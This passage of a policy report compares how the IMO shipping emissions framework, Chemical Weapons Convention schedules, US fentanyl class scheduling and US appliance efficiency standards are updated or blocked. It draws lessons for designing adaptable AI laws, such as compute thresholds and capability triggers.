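The US government then campaigned against the framework. In August 2025 four cabinet members warned that Washington would "not hesitate to retaliate" if other countries backed it, as quoted in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Warns of Retaliation if Global Shipping Emissions Pact Not Rejected*. On 10 October, days before the meeting, the administration said it was considering measures against countries that voted in favor, including closing US ports to ships under their flags, restricting visas and sanctioning officials, according to Ships & Ports' *U.S. Threatens Visa Restrictions, Sanctions Against Countries Backing IMO Emissions Plan*.

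The United States objected that the framework amounted to a global tax that would raise costs for consumers and shipping companies. The IMO rejects the word "tax" because ships pay only for emissions above the limits and the money goes to the fund, not to national treasuries. Still, the framework would have set the first global carbon price for any industry and gone well beyond MARPOL's usual subjects.

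The United States could have exempted its own ships by objecting after adoption, but the rules would still have applied to the foreign-flagged ships that carry most American trade. To avoid the cost, it had to stop the framework for everyone.

### The attempt to change the acceptance rule

On 15 October, the second day of the meeting, the United States asked the committee to use explicit acceptance for the framework. Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules* describes the debate. US delegates argued that a slower procedure suited such a divisive proposal, and accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Most countries that spoke wanted to keep tacit acceptance, the usual rule. Brazil said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and supporters complained that nobody had questioned the procedure until that day.

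Switching from tacit to explicit acceptance would have made the framework much easier to block, although the number of states needed to block it would hardly have changed. Under tacit acceptance, 36 of the 108 parties would have had to object in writing. Under explicit acceptance, 72 parties with at least half of the world's shipping tonnage would have had to accept, so 37 could have blocked the framework by doing nothing.

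The draft also set fixed dates, with the first year of monitoring due to begin on 1 January 2028. BIMCO warned in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that if acceptances came in slowly, some duties could become retroactive by the time the rules took effect.

The American argument had some merit. Governments designed tacit acceptance for technical updates, and legislatures generally expect a vote on measures that raise large sums. BIMCO, which wants to keep tacit acceptance, also agreed that the framework was unlike MARPOL's normal content. But the IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include such a fund if the parties wanted one, and the framework still needed a two-thirds vote. The proposal came days after the threats, which suggests that its main purpose was to stop the framework.

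The committee never voted on the acceptance rule. On 17 October Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the meeting for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to CIMAC (2025), an engine industry body. Adoption would have required a two-thirds majority, but postponing it took only a simple majority. States outside the air pollution annex could also vote on the adjournment but not on adoption, and at least 19 of the 127 delegations taking part must have come from such states.

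Fifteen countries that had supported the draft in April, including China, India and Panama, voted for the delay, and another ten, including Greece, Japan and South Korea, abstained (ENGINE, *The Week in Alt Fuels*, 2026). Together, these 25 countries made up two-fifths of April's majority.

It is hard to say how many of them moved because of American threats. Delegates reported bullying, but some governments had their own worries about cost, and a government could vote for delay without opposing the framework. The adjournment may even have helped the framework's supporters. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) suggests they had a strong chance of losing a vote on adoption.

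The adjournment also delayed three uncontroversial changes in the same package. One was a zone of stricter air pollution limits in the North-East Atlantic, which the committee adopted separately in spring 2026. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), the change enters into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after adoption, and the stricter limits apply a year later. Adoption in October 2025 could have brought it into force about six months earlier.

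### The second deferral

Sea and Job reported that the United States asked the IMO to "end consideration" of the framework before the spring 2026 session. The committee continued considering it but let governments propose new changes to the approved text. Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework remained largely intact after talks in September, despite pressure from the United States and several oil producers.

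A second round of talks, in late November, ended without an agreed text. Researchers at University College London, quoted in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026), said most of the states that spoke still supported the original design. But several delegations now argued that MARPOL's air pollution annex could not require payments, which would rule out the fund under any acceptance procedure.

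The IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned meeting and vote on adoption. Instead, the committee used the day for its regular session, which ended with a three-page outline and no legal text. In The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, calls this "tangible progress" but acknowledges that the outline "is not agreed text". The same article cites a Financial Times report that a US official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from countries that supported the measures.

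The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. It replaces the two sets of limits with a single set that would later split in two, and it leaves the numbers undecided. It also adds an option for shipping companies to invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, based on an idea from a group of countries including Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that companies could earn returns on those investments, so they might profit from missing their targets.

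Governments plan to meet again in April and October 2027. If they adopt a text in October, it could take effect in early 2029 at the earliest, given the 16-month minimum, and Carbon Brief expects ships to start complying by 2030. Compliance would then begin about seven years after members set the net-zero goal.

Tacit acceptance would account for only 16 months of those seven years. It solved the problem of the 1960s, when governments adopted changes and then neglected to accept them, but it can't help when a proposal doesn't get through the adoption vote. A shorter objection period would have made little difference to the Net-Zero Framework.

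The dispute also put the procedure at risk. Governments had stretched SOLAS to cover ports in 2002 because they agreed on the aim, but in 2025 they did not agree, and opponents challenged both the scope of MARPOL and the way its amendments take effect. A commentary in Lloyd's List warned that using explicit acceptance once would set "a dangerous precedent" for every later rule, including those unrelated to climate.

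An AI treaty could face the same problem. Governments might readily let a committee update security tests, then contest its powers the first time it tried to limit a product that a leading AI country wanted to sell. Clear limits on what the committee may change would give governments fewer grounds for that objection, but would also prevent the kind of improvisation that worked in 2002.

### Flag registries and the shipping industry

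The tonnage rule gives great weight to a few small states. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands account for 46.5% of the world's tonnage, according to a campaigner quoted by ENGINE. That figure is for deadweight, the load ships can carry, while the treaties use gross tonnage, a measure of volume. Still, the three would probably need only a little help from other states to block a change, even if all the rest supported it.

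Most of these ships belong to owners elsewhere, who pay to use the flag. Registries therefore depend on foreign shipowners as customers, and the American threat to close ports to ships under certain flags put that business at risk. Liberia and Panama backed the framework at first but later joined proposals for major revisions. The Marshall Islands had pressed for immediate adoption alongside its Pacific neighbors, but it did not join their similar submission in 2026. The timing is consistent with pressure on registries having worked, but it does not prove why the three governments acted as they did.

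Companies can also influence the IMO from inside national delegations. Governments choose their own delegates, and some have included employees of shipping companies or of the private firms that run their ship registries. Outsiders can rarely tell whose interests such a delegate is serving. Industry and environmental groups attend openly as observers, but according to BIMCO, governments excluded them from the decisive talks in April 2025. A company employee in a national delegation would not have faced that restriction.

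In this dispute, however, much of the organized shipping industry wanted the stricter rule. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, had supported the charges and the fund, and said after the adjournment that "the industry needs clarity". The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, warned that explicit acceptance could bring years or even decades of uncertainty. Both had commercial reasons, since a single global rule would spare shipowners different charges in each region and impose similar costs on their competitors. BIMCO was less enthusiastic and expected governments to reconsider the economic part first.

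The strongest resistance came from the United States and oil-exporting states. If there was regulatory capture, it seems to have worked more through governments protecting fuel producers than through shipping companies protecting themselves. The investment option is the best evidence for this, because there is no obvious reason for a rule meant to cut emissions to let companies profit from exceeding the limits.

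The tonnage rule has a practical purpose, since a shipping rule that excluded half the world's fleet would be hard to enforce. An AI treaty might weight votes by computing power for a similar reason. The United States and China would then hold most of the blocking power, and developers there would know to lobby those two governments.

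## Nerve agents and new drugs: adding items to control lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, like the shipping treaties, counts a government's silence as consent, but a single objecting government can force a vote. Those it regulates can also change what they make to evade it, a problem that ozone and shipping regulators mostly avoid. A weapons laboratory can develop a nerve agent that is on no list, and drug makers can slightly alter a banned compound and sell the new version until regulators ban that too. For both nerve agents and drugs, lawmakers have tried naming each new item and defining a whole class in advance.

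### How the chemical weapons list changes

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties. It bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people or animals, whether or not the chemical is on a list, a principle known as the general-purpose criterion. The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and open to inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Schedule 1, the strictest, is for chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for them.

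An amendment to the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention fails if any government votes against it, but Article XV sets out a simplified procedure for changing the schedules. Any party can send a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member governments, must recommend adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving it. All parties then have another 90 days to object to the recommendation.

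If no party objects, the recommendation becomes final. If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next annual conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. One party can therefore delay a change but can't block it alone. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general notifies the parties, and binds all of them, including any that objected.

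### From Salisbury to Schedule 1

Soviet scientists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations. Listing them might have exposed intelligence sources and told other countries about a new type of weapon. The treaty's schedules then stayed the same for more than 20 years.

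On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain later charged two Russian intelligence officers, while Russia denied any involvement. Most of the dates below come from Kelle (2022), *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, and the date of entry into force comes from SIPRI, a peace research institute.

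| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 March 2018 | Poisoning in Salisbury |
| 12 April 2018 | OPCW report confirms Britain's identification of the chemical |
| 30 June 2018 | Second poisoning, in nearby Amesbury, which leads to a death |
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submit a joint proposal |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits a rival proposal |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
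| 25 February 2019 | Executive Council rejects the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first recommendation and Burundi to the second |
| 24 September 2019 | Russia drops part of its proposal |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts both proposals |
| 7 June 2020 | Changes take effect |

The response took 27 months, and more than seven of them passed before any government filed a proposal. Guatemala raised the idea of changing the schedules in early April 2018, and Russia itself asked the director-general to draft a change two weeks later. But as Kelle points out, the governments calling for a draft did not fully understand that a member state had to make a formal request.

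Russia objected five days before the 90-day window closed. If it hadn't, the joint proposal could have taken effect in about October 2019, so this delayed the proposal by roughly eight months.

### Two proposals and one gavel

Both proposals covered the Salisbury agent. The joint proposal defined two broad families of chemicals, which Kelle estimates have some 300 billion theoretically possible members. Russia proposed five groups. The first two covered only seven chemicals from the same families, and the third added one more Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different type of chemical that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The fifth contained chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks.

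Arms Control Today's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* reports that Russia called the joint proposal "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view". Russia argued that such broad families might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity, and also that two families might not be enough. The first point is a fair criticism of any class definition. But Russia, the country accused of the attack, was asking for a list of seven chemicals, which would have been much easier to evade.

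The OPCW's technical staff helped break the deadlock by finding that the fifth Russian group did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. This gave other governments a reason to reject the group that was unrelated to Salisbury. According to McLeish in *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Russia then dropped the group, which cleared the way for consensus. The sponsors of the joint proposal had refused to merge the two texts, so the conference adopted them as separate decisions with one fall of the gavel. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that this took a few seconds and drew applause.

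The decisions also required little of Russia. The new entries do not use the word "Novichok", and governments did not have to declare laboratories they had already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia had announced plans to demolish the research center where former Soviet scientists say the agents were developed. Few commercial interests were at stake, since the OPCW's scientific advisers had reportedly found no peaceful uses for Novichoks.

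Russia would probably have lost a vote anyway. In the same week, the conference passed the OPCW's budget over Russian and Chinese opposition, by 106 votes to 19 with 17 abstentions. This is better evidence for the value of a voting rule than anything in the ozone record, because governments at the OPCW do outvote one another.

Outsiders had little part in the process. The OPCW did not publish the details of the Russian proposal, and they became public only when the US Commerce Department asked for comments on how the additions might affect companies.

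In August 2020, less than three months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on any schedule. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The timing does not prove that the poisoners chose the agent to avoid the list, and secret weapons programs are unlikely to declare their work in any case. Using the agent was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, so its absence from the schedules affected declarations and inspections but not the ban.

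An AI law could separate its duties in the same way. It could prohibit certain uses of any model, such as attacks on power grids, and use a list or threshold only to decide which developers must report and accept inspections. An outdated list or threshold would then weaken oversight, but the prohibited uses would still be illegal.

### Temporary bans on new drugs

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 also sorts substances into schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which people can legally make or possess only for approved research. To add a drug permanently, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) needs the health department's scientific and medical evaluation, which covers eight factors. If the health department recommends against control, the DEA can't add the drug. The rulemaking generally takes months or years.

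In 1984 Congress created a faster procedure for controlling drugs that pose an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The DEA has to consider only three of the usual eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scale and the risk to public health. It must publish a notice, inform the health department and wait at least 30 days before issuing a temporary order, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. The order can last two years, or three if the DEA has started permanent proceedings. Until 2012 such orders could last one year, with a possible six-month extension.

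Thirty days is far shorter than the treaties' waiting periods, but the procedure also has fewer safeguards. Courts can review permanent scheduling orders but not temporary ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* (2025).

Even this procedure had trouble keeping up with synthetic drugs. Once the DEA banned a compound, manufacturers could alter it slightly and sell a version not yet on the list. Officials compared the work to whack-a-mole. Chip designers have similarly built products that fall just below a legal limit.

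Congress had tried to solve the problem in 1986 with a law on "analogues", or close chemical relatives. Under that law, courts treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if it is similar enough to a listed one and someone intends it for human consumption. But prosecutors have to prove the similarity in each case, usually with competing experts, and juries can reach opposite conclusions about the same substance.

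### The fentanyl class ban

Fentanyl is a prescription painkiller 50 to 100 times as potent as morphine. It is in Schedule II because doctors use it, but traffickers also sell it, along with many close variants. On 6 February 2018 the DEA temporarily put a whole class of "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I. The order covers any substance that differs from fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways, unless another entry already controls it. The class includes thousands of substances, some of which may not exist yet.

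The breadth of the class made it hard for the DEA to make the ban permanent. Health officials doubted they could complete an eight-factor evaluation of so many substances, most of which nobody had studied. Congress therefore extended the order in February 2020, on the day it was due to expire. By June 2025 Congress had extended it ten times, most recently in a spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act, made the ban permanent on 16 July 2025.

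By then, the two-year emergency measure had lasted almost seven and a half years. The expiry dates had some effect, since Congress ordered a study of the ban when it passed the first extension. But for years lawmakers kept extending the order instead of settling the disputes over research and sentencing. Expiry dates in AI rules could easily lead lawmakers to do the same.

### Whether new variants became rarer

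The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs, published the study that Congress ordered, *Synthetic Opioids*, in 2021. It found that law enforcement reports of fentanyl variants that the DEA had not listed by name fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019.

The drop is smaller than it looks, because the DEA had listed 11 variants individually shortly before the class order, so they no longer counted as unlisted. Those variants accounted for another 5,065 reports in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, only 17% fewer than before, assuming that the earlier count included those variants.

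Still, the low figure of 787 is encouraging. If the old pattern had continued, manufacturers would have replaced the 11 listed variants with new ones, and reports of unlisted variants would have stayed high. The class ban may have discouraged manufacturers from doing so, but GAO did not determine the cause. China, a major source of fentanyl, imposed its own class ban in May 2019. The DEA credits both bans and the individual listings.

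Traffickers could also sell ordinary fentanyl. US border seizures of fentanyl and its variants from China fell from 352 in fiscal 2018 to 10 in the first ten months of fiscal 2020, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. The decline in Chinese shipments began before China's ban, and the data combine fentanyl and its variants.

Overdose deaths kept rising. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites provisional estimates of more than 93,000 deaths in 2020, over 60% of them involving synthetic opioids. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that opposed making the ban permanent, concluded that the 2018 order had failed to reduce deaths or trafficking. But total deaths are a poor test of a ban on variants, because most trafficking cases involve fentanyl itself. In fiscal year 2024, federal courts sentenced 3,639 people for trafficking fentanyl and 348 for trafficking its variants.

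The second figure was 126 in 2019, so sentences for variants nearly tripled over five years. Because fentanyl sentences quadrupled over the same period, the increase may not mean that variants had returned. The figures also generally combine individually listed variants with those covered only by the class ban. Congress made the ban permanent without good data on its effect.

### Naming items or defining a class

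The nerve agent and drug cases suggest the following comparison.

| | Naming each item | Defining a class |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence needed | Evidence about that item | Evidence about some members, extended to the rest |
| How to evade it | Make a close variant | Make something outside the definition |
| Typical mistake | Misses dangerous items | Includes harmless or useful ones |
| How to correct it | Add items | Remove items or redraw the class |

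The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) reports criticism that the law's definition of the fentanyl class leaves out dangerous opioids unrelated to fentanyl and includes substances that may have no effect. A class can also be hard to apply. A chemist can usually tell whether a substance belongs to one of the Novichok families, but Kelle warns that many officials who enforce the rules cannot. The HALT Fentanyl Act lets the attorney general publish a list of substances in the class, but an unlisted substance is still illegal if it fits the definition.

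Scientists object that Schedule I status makes it harder to find out whether a drug is useful. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, is an opioid, and researchers want to study fentanyl-like compounds for vaccines and diagnostic tests. Getting the required permission from their institution, their state and the federal government can take more than a year. Some researchers described a catch-22, in which Schedule I status marks a drug as having no medical use and also obstructs the research that could show it has one.

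The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 researchers who applied to study the class, and that a single approved research plan could cover many substances in it. For applications received by January 2020, the median federal review took about two months once the paperwork was complete. These figures suggest that the process worked well for applicants, but they exclude researchers who never applied. One researcher told GAO that his small institution lacked the resources to manage the process.

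Congress responded to some of these complaints in 2025 with the HALT Fentanyl Act. Scientists can start within 30 days of notifying the DEA if they already have a suitable registration and their project has either federal health or veterans' funding or FDA permission for human testing. For others who qualify for the simplified process, the DEA must decide within 45 days either to register them or to formally order them to show why it should not refuse. Researchers already working on a newly listed drug can usually continue while the DEA considers their application.

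Defense lawyers and civil rights groups objected for a different reason: the class ban could let courts convict people over harmless substances. Under the analogue law, prosecutors had to prove that a substance acted much like a controlled drug, but under the class ban they only have to show that its structure fits the definition. The groups also feared long mandatory sentences for trace amounts, and Human Rights Watch's *Groups Urge US to End Emergency Scheduling of Fentanyl-related Substances* (2021) warned that the ban would worsen racial disparities in prison.

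Prosecutors replied that the ban would save money on expert witnesses and make verdicts more consistent. They had used it rarely, in eight cases by December 2020. But consistency does not resolve the objection about harmless substances, because courts could consistently convict people who had sold something with no effect. The danger is plausible because the government has found two fentanyl variants with no potential for abuse, though both are outside the class. Right on Crime, a conservative group that favors criminal justice reform, called the original order understandable but warned that simply extending it could lead to unjust prosecutions.

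In 2019 a group of federal agencies, including the justice and health departments, recommended a compromise in which Congress would keep the class ban but make it quicker to remove substances with little or no potential for abuse. The HALT Fentanyl Act left out the quicker removal process and expressly applied mandatory minimum sentences to the class. Anyone who wants to remove a harmless substance from the class must now persuade Congress or go through the full eight-factor evaluation, which was not required to ban it.

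A compute threshold also defines a class, because it covers future models without evidence of what each one can do. Naming models individually would be more precise, but a developer could avoid the rule by releasing a new version. If legislators choose a class, they could require the regulator to decide exemption requests within a fixed period and to demand no more evidence for exempting a model than for including it. The fentanyl case suggests that this process should be in the original law, since Congress had more than five years to act on the agencies' recommendation and still left it out.

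## US appliance standards: a regulator that may tighten but not loosen

Congress barred the US Energy Department from relaxing efficiency standards for household appliances. This is stricter than its approach to the fentanyl class, where it left officials a slow way to remove a harmless substance. The department sets standards for more than 60 categories of appliances and industrial equipment under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Under an anti-backsliding clause, 42 U.S.C. 6295(o)(1), the energy secretary "may not prescribe any amended standard" that raises a product's maximum energy use or lowers its minimum efficiency. The clause also covers water use for showerheads, faucets, toilets and urinals.

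Congress added the clause in 1987. A 1978 law had ordered the department to set mandatory standards for home appliances, but the department missed several deadlines and then decided in 1983 that none of nine priority products needed a standard. A federal appeals court rejected that decision for lack of evidence. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and appliance makers then negotiated a compromise, which Congress enacted. The 1987 law set specific standards and dates for reviewing them, and it allowed the department to tighten the standards but not loosen them. Manufacturers got national standards in place of a growing number of differing state ones.

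### What the department must show

Since 2007 the department has had to review each standard within six years of the last rule that set or changed it. It must either propose a stricter standard or publish a finding that no change is needed. After such a finding, it must review the standard again within three years.

A stricter standard must be technologically feasible and economically justified, and it must save a "significant" amount of energy, a term the statute doesn't define. The department judges economic justification by weighing benefits against burdens using seven factors, including total energy savings and the economic effect on manufacturers and consumers. It must choose the largest efficiency improvement that meets these requirements. Manufacturers usually get three or five years to comply.

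The Department of Energy says that a revision typically takes at least three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026) gives the example of air conditioners for computer rooms. The department amended the standard for these units in 2012, began reviewing it in 2019 and issued the next one in 2023.

### The air-conditioner case

SEER, the efficiency measure for central air conditioners, is the cooling a unit delivers over a season divided by the electricity it uses. In 1987 Congress set a minimum of 10 for the most common type and gave the department until January 1994 to decide whether to change it. The department published a new minimum of 13 on 22 January 2001, seven years late and two days after George W. Bush became president. Manufacturers had until January 2006 to comply. Moving from 10 to 13 cuts the electricity needed for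 the same cooling by 23%.

The manufacturers' trade association asked for a standard of 12, which would have cut energy use by 17%. In February 2001 the department postponed the new rule's effective date without taking public comment, and in April it suspended the rule indefinitely. In May 2002 it lowered the standard from 13 to 12. It also issued a definition under which the anti-backsliding clause would apply only after a standard's effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration.

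NRDC, consumer groups and ten states sued. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham* (2004), the Second Circuit ruled that the clause applies as soon as the department publishes a final standard, even though manufacturers have years to comply. The court treated publication as the step that completes a standard because the statute measures the department's deadlines by publication. Under the department's reading, officials could have avoided the clause forever by suspending each new standard or repeatedly reconsidering it.

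The judges added that the rollback would have failed even under the department's reading of the law, because the February postponement was illegal. The department had argued that it had no time for public comment, which the judges called "an emergency of DOE's own making". They noted that a manufacturer who thinks a standard is too strict has 60 days to ask an appeals court to review it, as the trade association had done.

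*Air-Conditioner SEER 13 Standard Now Final* (BuildingGreen, 2004) reports that the department and the manufacturers declined to appeal. The SEER 13 minimum applied from January 2006, more than 12 years after the department first asked for comments on a new standard. The clause kept the standard from being weakened, but it could not make up for the department's earlier delay.

### The light-bulb backstop

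In 2007 Congress tried to address delay with a preset trigger. It told the Department of Energy to begin reviewing standards for ordinary light bulbs by January 2014 and to issue any stricter rule by January 2017. If the department failed to complete the process, or its rule saved too little energy, then from 1 January 2020 it had to ban the sale of bulbs that gave less than 45 lumens per watt.

A lumen is a unit of visible light. An old 60-watt incandescent bulb gives about 800 lumens, or 13 per watt. Under the backstop, an equally bright bulb could use no more than about 18 watts. LED bulbs met this limit easily, but ordinary incandescent and halogen bulbs did not.

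From late 2011 until 2017, Congress hindered its own schedule with spending laws that barred the department from using money to carry out or enforce standards for incandescent bulbs. The January 2017 deadline passed without a new standard, though that month the outgoing Obama administration widened the legal definition of an ordinary bulb to include many decorative and reflector types.

The Trump administration withdrew the wider definition in September 2019, before it took effect. In December it decided that stricter standards for incandescent bulbs were not economically justified, and argued that the backstop did not apply. On its reading, the 2017 deadline mattered only if the secretary had first decided that the standards needed tightening, and no secretary had. Opponents replied that the department could then escape the backstop by never making a decision, which was the failure Congress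 had tried to guard against. States challenging the narrower definition relied heavily on *Abraham* in the *GSL Definition State Brief*.

The administration changed before the courts settled the dispute. In May 2022 the Biden administration restored the wider definition and concluded that the backstop did apply. It phased in enforcement and began full enforcement against retailers in August 2023, 43 months after the statutory date. California had a shorter wait because the 2007 law let it adopt the 45-lumen standard early.

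The backstop still helped somewhat, because Congress had already chosen the number and officials in 2022 did not need to show that 45 lumens per watt was economically justified. But the department had to decide whether it had itself failed, and two administrations reached opposite answers about the same events. Congress could have avoided most of the argument by applying the 45-lumen minimum on a fixed date unless an equally strict rule was already in force.

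### Missed deadlines and lawsuits

The department had missed 17 statutory deadlines for standards by 1997 and 25 by 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2021 it reported that 33 rulemakings were late, equal to about half of its standards. Twenty-five of these had missed the deadline for periodic review.

The statute lets outsiders sue over missed deadlines, and they have often had to. In 2016 officials signed four finished rules but did not publish them. California, NRDC and others sued, and the department published the rules in January 2020 after a court ordered it to. In a later court-approved settlement, the department agreed to release 20 more final rules during 2023 and 2024. Lawsuits have produced standards, but usually years after the deadline.

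Trying to move faster also carries legal risk. In August 2026 a federal appeals court in New Orleans struck down the 2024 standards for stoves and ovens, as KSL's *US appeals court voids Biden-era efficiency rule for stoves, ovens* reports. The department had used a shortened procedure meant for uncontroversial rules, although it knew many states had opposed a similar proposal the year before.

### Attempts to weaken standards since 2025

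The clause restrains the department but not Congress. In 2025 Congress and President Trump used the Congressional Review Act to revoke three recent standards, for gas-fired instantaneous water heaters, walk-in coolers and freezers, and commercial refrigerators. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a revoked rule in substantially the same form without new legislation, so tightening the standards for those three products is now harder.

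In May 2025 the department announced a much larger effort that included 24 actions on efficiency and water standards. Of these, 21 were proposals, one was a request for information, and two were final rules that have since taken effect. One final rule repealed the definition of a showerhead, and the other removed a group of gas products from the program. Both followed the approach officials used for light bulbs in 2019, changing which products a standard covered rather than the standard's number.

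For the proposals that would change numerical standards, the department argues that the clause protects only the levels Congress wrote into the statute, and that officials can undo whatever earlier officials added. It also argues that the clause covers only products named in the statute and does not apply to some water standards. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Energy Efficiency Standards Program* (2025) finds that *Abraham* seems to conflict with parts of this reading. In that case, the court protected a minimum of 13 set by regulation, even though the department's replacement of 12 was still above the statutory 10. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can't Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025) argues that the rollbacks are plainly illegal. The department's argument on water is stronger, because another appeals court has ruled that the department has no power to limit water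 use by dishwashers and washing machines.

*Abraham* binds courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, so judges elsewhere could disagree with it. The Supreme Court has also set aside a ruling that upheld standards for furnaces and water heaters, and told the lower court to reconsider the case in light of the administration's plan to revise those standards, according to Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules*. The order left the standards in place.

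In July 2026 the department proposed changing its procedure for setting future standards. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Proposes Significant Changes to Energy Conservation Standards Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that the extra steps would apply only when the department wanted to tighten a standard or extend it to more products. Energy savings would count as significant only if they reached 10% of a product's energy use over 30 years, or 2 quads. A quad is a quadrillion British thermal units, roughly 1% of the energy the United States uses in a year. Since the statute already makes standards hard to loosen, a procedure that also made them hard to tighten would leave many unchanged.

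A minimum for energy savings can be reasonable. The department adopted a lower one in 2020, of 10% or 0.3 quads, and dropped it the next year without using it. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the 0.3-quad figure would have stopped 14 of the 26 rulemakings completed from 2013 to 2017, but lost only 8% of the combined energy savings from all 26. But small savings can be worth having if they cost manufacturers little. The Appliance Standards Awareness Project, which campaigns for efficiency standards, called the 2026 plan an "obstacle course of restrictions". The comment period closed on 21 August. A later administration could reverse the new procedure, as the Biden administration did with the 2020 version.

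### Permanent protection and permanent mistakes

The clause protects companies as well as the public. A manufacturer that has paid to redesign a product would lose money if the department later let its rivals resume selling the old version. Walton (2026), in *Stakeholders square off over proposed DOE appliance program changes*, reports that manufacturers welcomed a more predictable process but said it should not "apply retroactively to standards already finalized". Companies that have not yet spent much on a new standard may feel differently.

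The main drawback is that the department can't correct a standard that turns out to be too strict. It forecasts energy prices, sales and buyers' habits over 30 years, and some of those forecasts will be wrong. In 2016 it estimated that the most efficient option for industrial pumps would save 0.38 quads. By 2021 its estimate had fallen by about a third, to 0.25. If a similar error made a standard uneconomic, only a court or Congress could relax it, and the 60-day deadline for going to court would have long passed. A bill that the House passed in February 2026 would let the secretary revoke such standards, but it would also end the six-year reviews, which would remove much of the pressure to tighten. In August the bill was still with a Senate committee.

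The clause may also make officials slower to tighten, since they have good reason to wait for more evidence or choose a weaker standard if they can't undo a mistake. The record doesn't show how large this effect is. The department was already missing deadlines before the clause existed, and Congress caused some of the later delay, including through a 1995 moratorium on new standards.

Mistakes of this kind tend to shrink with time for appliances, because efficient parts usually get cheaper. With a fixed compute threshold, the mistakes grow as training runs get larger, and companies are already pressing the EU to raise its threshold. An anti-backsliding clause would therefore suit an AI law's duties, such as the required level of security for model weights, better than the threshold that decides who has those duties.

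That would leave open the loophole that officials used for bulbs and showerheads. An agency barred from weakening a security duty could still redefine "frontier model" so that fewer developers had to meet it. Legislators could narrow the loophole by letting the agency raise the threshold only after a published finding that the newly exempt models lack certain dangerous abilities.

### Preset triggers in AI law

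In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislators pass rules now that take effect only if AI develops in a particular way. Some rules would respond to AI's effects on society. For example, the law could automatically increase unemployment benefits if job losses mounted. Others would respond to the models themselves. Once a model reached a set benchmark score, developers could no longer train on material about human behavioral weaknesses, because it might teach a model to manipulate people.

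Two advantages of the proposal are that legislators would not have to agree on which future is likely, and developers would know beforehand what requirements each advance would bring. Several leading developers have already made voluntary "if-then" commitments, which require a matching safeguard for each dangerous capability. Skladany considers these commitments insufficient because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and let each company decide which safeguards are enough.

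A trigger based on unemployment could use official statistics, although people would still argue about whether AI had caused the job losses. Capability triggers have no such established measure. If a law required stronger security once a model could break into a well-defended company network, the AI Security Institute's results of December 2026 would seem to meet that condition, but a developer could dispute them because of how the institute set up the test. The light-bulb trigger depended on little more than whether officials had finished a rulemaking by a certain date, and it still led to years of argument.

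The developer knows the model best, but it would be deciding whether to put itself under stricter rules, and it could avoid the trigger by not testing very hard. A regulator has less to gain financially, but its decision might change after an election, as it did for light bulbs. A public testing institute with a legal right of access to models is probably the best choice, if the statute names the test, the setup and the score in advance. The statute could also apply the stricter duty on a fixed date unless the institute published a finding that no model had met the condition. Delay would then increase protection, and a developer that disagreed could challenge the finding in court.

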